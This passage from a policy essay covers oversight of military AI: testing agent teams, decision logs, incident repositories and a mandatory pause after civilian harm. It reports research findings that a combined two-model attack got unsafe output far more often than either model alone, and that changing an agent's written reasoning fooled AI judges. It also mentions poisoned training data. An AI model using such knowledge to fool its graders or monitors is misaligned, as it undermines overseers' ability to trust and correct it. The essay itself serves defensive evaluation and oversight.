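2. Require a person's decision at defined escalation thresholds.
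3. Make the software's outputs transparent enough for people to question.
4. Keep decision logs that an auditor can check.
5. Train operators to understand how the software shapes what they notice, as well as how to use it.

This is a good list of places to look for trouble, but the essay sets no thresholds, and it calls the effects on people "measurable" without giving any measurements. It also overstates the Pentagon's rules by saying that Directive 3000.09 mandates human involvement in every operational use of AI. The directive covers weapons and leaves out most planning software. A planted-error test every few months would provide these measurements and show whether a unit is sliding from one level to the next.

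### Testing software made of agents

The software also needs testing, which is harder when it consists of AI agents. In June 2026 the Department of War launched Agent Network, whose agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present options to commanders. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard and colleagues examined how much confidence existing test methods could justify in such systems.

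They screened 26 documents, mostly from Western military organisations, and extracted 240 testing practices. For each practice, they worked out what testers have to assume about a system before the result means anything. They also interviewed a dozen specialists, chosen from people they knew. They arrived at eight assumptions:

- Testers can describe the range of possible behaviour in advance.
- They can also specify the inputs.
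- The set of connected tools and systems stays fixed.
- Repeated trials come from a stable process.
- Test evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change.
- The objective doesn't shift.
- Parts that work separately are a reliable guide to how they work together.
- A person can supervise the system and has time to step in.

Richard and colleagues argue that agents weaken all eight. In one of their scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of the sea around a group of ships and retains information from one watch to the next. It passes on its own inferences along with sensor observations, and the relieving officer can't tell them apart. The system no longer behaves as it did when it passed its tests, but nothing triggers a new test because nobody has changed the software. In another scenario, three agents separately plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each plan is sound,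 but the plans assume different timetables, and the conflict appears only when the software combines them.

Test results may therefore be accurate and still say little about the system in the field. The remedy Richard and colleagues propose is to make narrower claims. A tester probably can't show that a planning agent is reliable in general, but might show it for one role with a fixed set of tools. Their other suggestions include:

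- running the same task many times to measure how much the results vary
- checking every step the agent took, because an acceptable final plan can hide an unsafe route to it
- having a separate program check high-consequence actions against fixed rules before they go ahead
- planting faults where one agent hands work to another, to see how far they spread
- testing the whole team again when an agent joins or the structure changes
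- keeping a frozen copy of the approved system and feeding it live inputs, to see how far the one in use has drifted
- giving test evidence an expiry date, and naming someone to answer for the remaining uncertainty

The case for testing whole teams is strong. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker who combined two models got unsafe output 43% of the time, though each model complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. AI models used to grade the thousands of steps in such tests are easy to fool. In one study, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the AI judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues would use AI judges to decide what to look at first, not to certify anything.

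They worked only from public documents and interviews, and ran no tests. Many of the methods they recommend are new and untried in military headquarters. They did not assess how to test human supervision, which they call the largest gap. They say such testing requires experiments with people and a stable measure of the software's performance. Until someone sets criteria for supervision, they write, a promise of human oversight shows that an operator is present but not that the operator oversees anything.

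### A flight planner and a targeting tool

The best time to demand logs, stop controls and tests is before the purchase, because a supplier has little reason to add features that the contract doesn't mention. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether the Pentagon's rules for buying software prompt anyone to make these demands. They traced two hypothetical programmes through the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the main US procedure for buying military software.

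Ordinary software checks are generally enough for a conventional flight planner that finds fuel-efficient routes. The same inputs give the same route every time, and a reviewer checks whether the planner has used the fuel, weight and weather figures correctly. An AI targeting tool combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets. Its user has to supervise recommendations based on probabilities, recognise when conditions differ from those the tool can handle, and be able to override it or switch it off. Ordinary software checks don't establish whether the user can do any of this.

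Lugo and Davis rated the guidance for the targeting tool in five areas. Only testing received full marks, but the important details are in supplementary documents that a programme office might miss. The guidance was partial on data, on security and traceability, on later updates and on human oversight. The Pentagon has many principles on responsible AI, but the pathway requires no oversight plan and has no review at which a programme must show that a person can really override the tool.

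The two researchers recommend a separate branch of the pathway for AI, which would require buyers to document the training data, set the conditions that trigger retraining, rollback or fresh approval, and include human oversight in the formal reviews. This seems sensible and fairly cheap. However, one researcher did all the rating, and programme offices may fill some of the gaps themselves in practice. The contrast between AI and conventional software is also a little too sharp, because a conventional route planner can contain hidden choices too. In the earlier ambulance example, a lieutenant's 60/40 weighting decided the route, and a reviewer who checked only the arithmetic would have missed that choice.

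### What records to keep

An inspector can't reconstruct a decision from the signature on it. For every approval, the system should record:

- the data shown: the images and reports on the approver's screen, their dates, and which ones the approver opened
- the options: those the software offered, those it generated but withheld, and why
- the settings: weights, prohibitions, the version of the model, anything it remembered from earlier sessions, and who last changed each of these
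- the approver, and the delegation that gave them authority
- the times at which the proposal appeared, the approver decided and the units acted
- later changes to the target, limits or software, and who agreed to them

Such a record can change who is held responsible for a mistake. Suppose a major approves a strike at 14:02 and it hits a clinic. If her screen showed a recent photograph with a red crescent on the roof, she has to explain why she approved the strike. If the software had that photograph but displayed only three others, investigators should talk to whoever configured the display. If an engineer changed the weights at 13:40 without an officer's agreement, the engineer shares the responsibility. If someone moved the aim point at 14:05, the strike that hit the clinic was not the one she approved. Without the record, the major will probably be blamed because hers is the only name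 on the form.

Investigators also need to know which version of the system was running. Lugo and Davis found no clear requirement to link each release to its data, model and settings. After a bad recommendation, a programme office might therefore be unable to tell whether the cause was an attack on the code, poisoned training data, a compromised model or a faulty component from another supplier. It might also have trouble restoring a version that worked.

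Richard and colleagues note that a log can show which documents and memories an agent used without establishing which of them caused its behaviour. Investigators can test this by replaying a run with its recorded inputs and changing one at a time, but the replay reproduces only what the system recorded. A log can also show that an officer opened a document, but not that the officer read it, and officers who know that the system logs every click may open everything just to appear thorough. The unit under inspection should not be able to edit its own log, so someone outside the unit should hold a copy.

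### Incident reports and the test office

A log helps explain one failure, but other headquarters learn from it only if someone shares the lesson. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would create what the committee called a "centralized incident reporting repository", according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). The Arms Control Association reports that the repository would track system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially useful because they reveal the same weaknesses before anyone dies. The mistaken plan to board a Chinese ship would clearly belong in the repository.

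A House subcommittee proposed a similar programme. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that it would cover AI problems from development and testing to operation. Brown, in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, says it includes protected disclosures but that other details are vague. Protection matters because an officer who nearly approved a strike on a school has strong reasons to keep quiet. Congress should also expect the number of reports to rise at first. A command that reports no incidents may be excellent, or its people may be afraid to report them.

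The Senate draft would also make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that these systems work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". That is the right standard, since an enemy will try to deceive the software. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, even as the draft gives it a large new job. Congress can refuse the cut. The draft would also give the proposed drone command some testing authority. A command can usefully test its own equipment, but it shouldn't make the final decision on whether it is safe to use.

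Some of this work is already under way. LawAI, which studies AI law, notes that the fiscal 2026 defence act requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses. The negotiated bill for 2027, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has a section on the test office's deputy directors and access to its annual reports. The bill also lists a "test and evaluation repository", which is different from an incident repository.

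### A mandatory pause after grave civilian harm

A force can report an incident and still use the same system again. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, Brian Hudson proposes a law that would require the force to stop using the system for similar missions for a time after credible evidence of grave civilian harm. Independent reviewers would examine the data and how people approved the strike, and the public would learn what part the system played. Hudson borrows the idea from software companies that stop new releases when a service fails too often. The rule would not treat every civilian death as a crime or ban military AI.

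Hudson argues that families should not have to wait through months of secrecy, as they have after Minab, to learn what went wrong. The Red Cross has recommended retesting or suspending AI systems when serious doubts arise about their safety or legality. But there is no automatic trigger for a pause, so the decision is left to the people with the most to lose from pausing.

The first military objection to the rule is about speed. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* notes that an adversary may let machines act without any human review, which can make a review step "both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage". The argument applies only to certain decisions in which speed is decisive, and the article says it is not a general case for autonomy. As with objections to other kinds of pause, this one is much stronger for missile defence than for strikes on buildings.

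Commanders could also object that a pause may lead to more civilian deaths. If the software makes strikes more precise, as its supporters argue, a staff that goes back to older methods during a war may make more mistakes. An enemy might fake evidence of a massacre, or put civilians in danger, to get the system switched off. A full public explanation could also reveal how the force gathers intelligence.

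These are good reasons to write the rule narrowly. After a wrong strike on a fixed target, a force could suspend software recommendations for other fixed targets whose entries are equally old or come from the same source, and leave air defence and logistics alone. At the pace of the war with Iran, even a three-day halt to all strikes would delay attacks on only about 1,000 targets, and this rule would affect only some of them. The independent reviewers, not the command that carried out the strike, should judge whether the evidence is credible. They could publish what the software recommended and what people checked without naming an intelligence source.

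The command would still want to restart quickly, perhaps before the reviewers had finished. The rule should therefore require that, before any restart, somebody corrects the faulty data, checks similar entries, and runs a planted-error test that includes the kind of mistake that caused the deaths.
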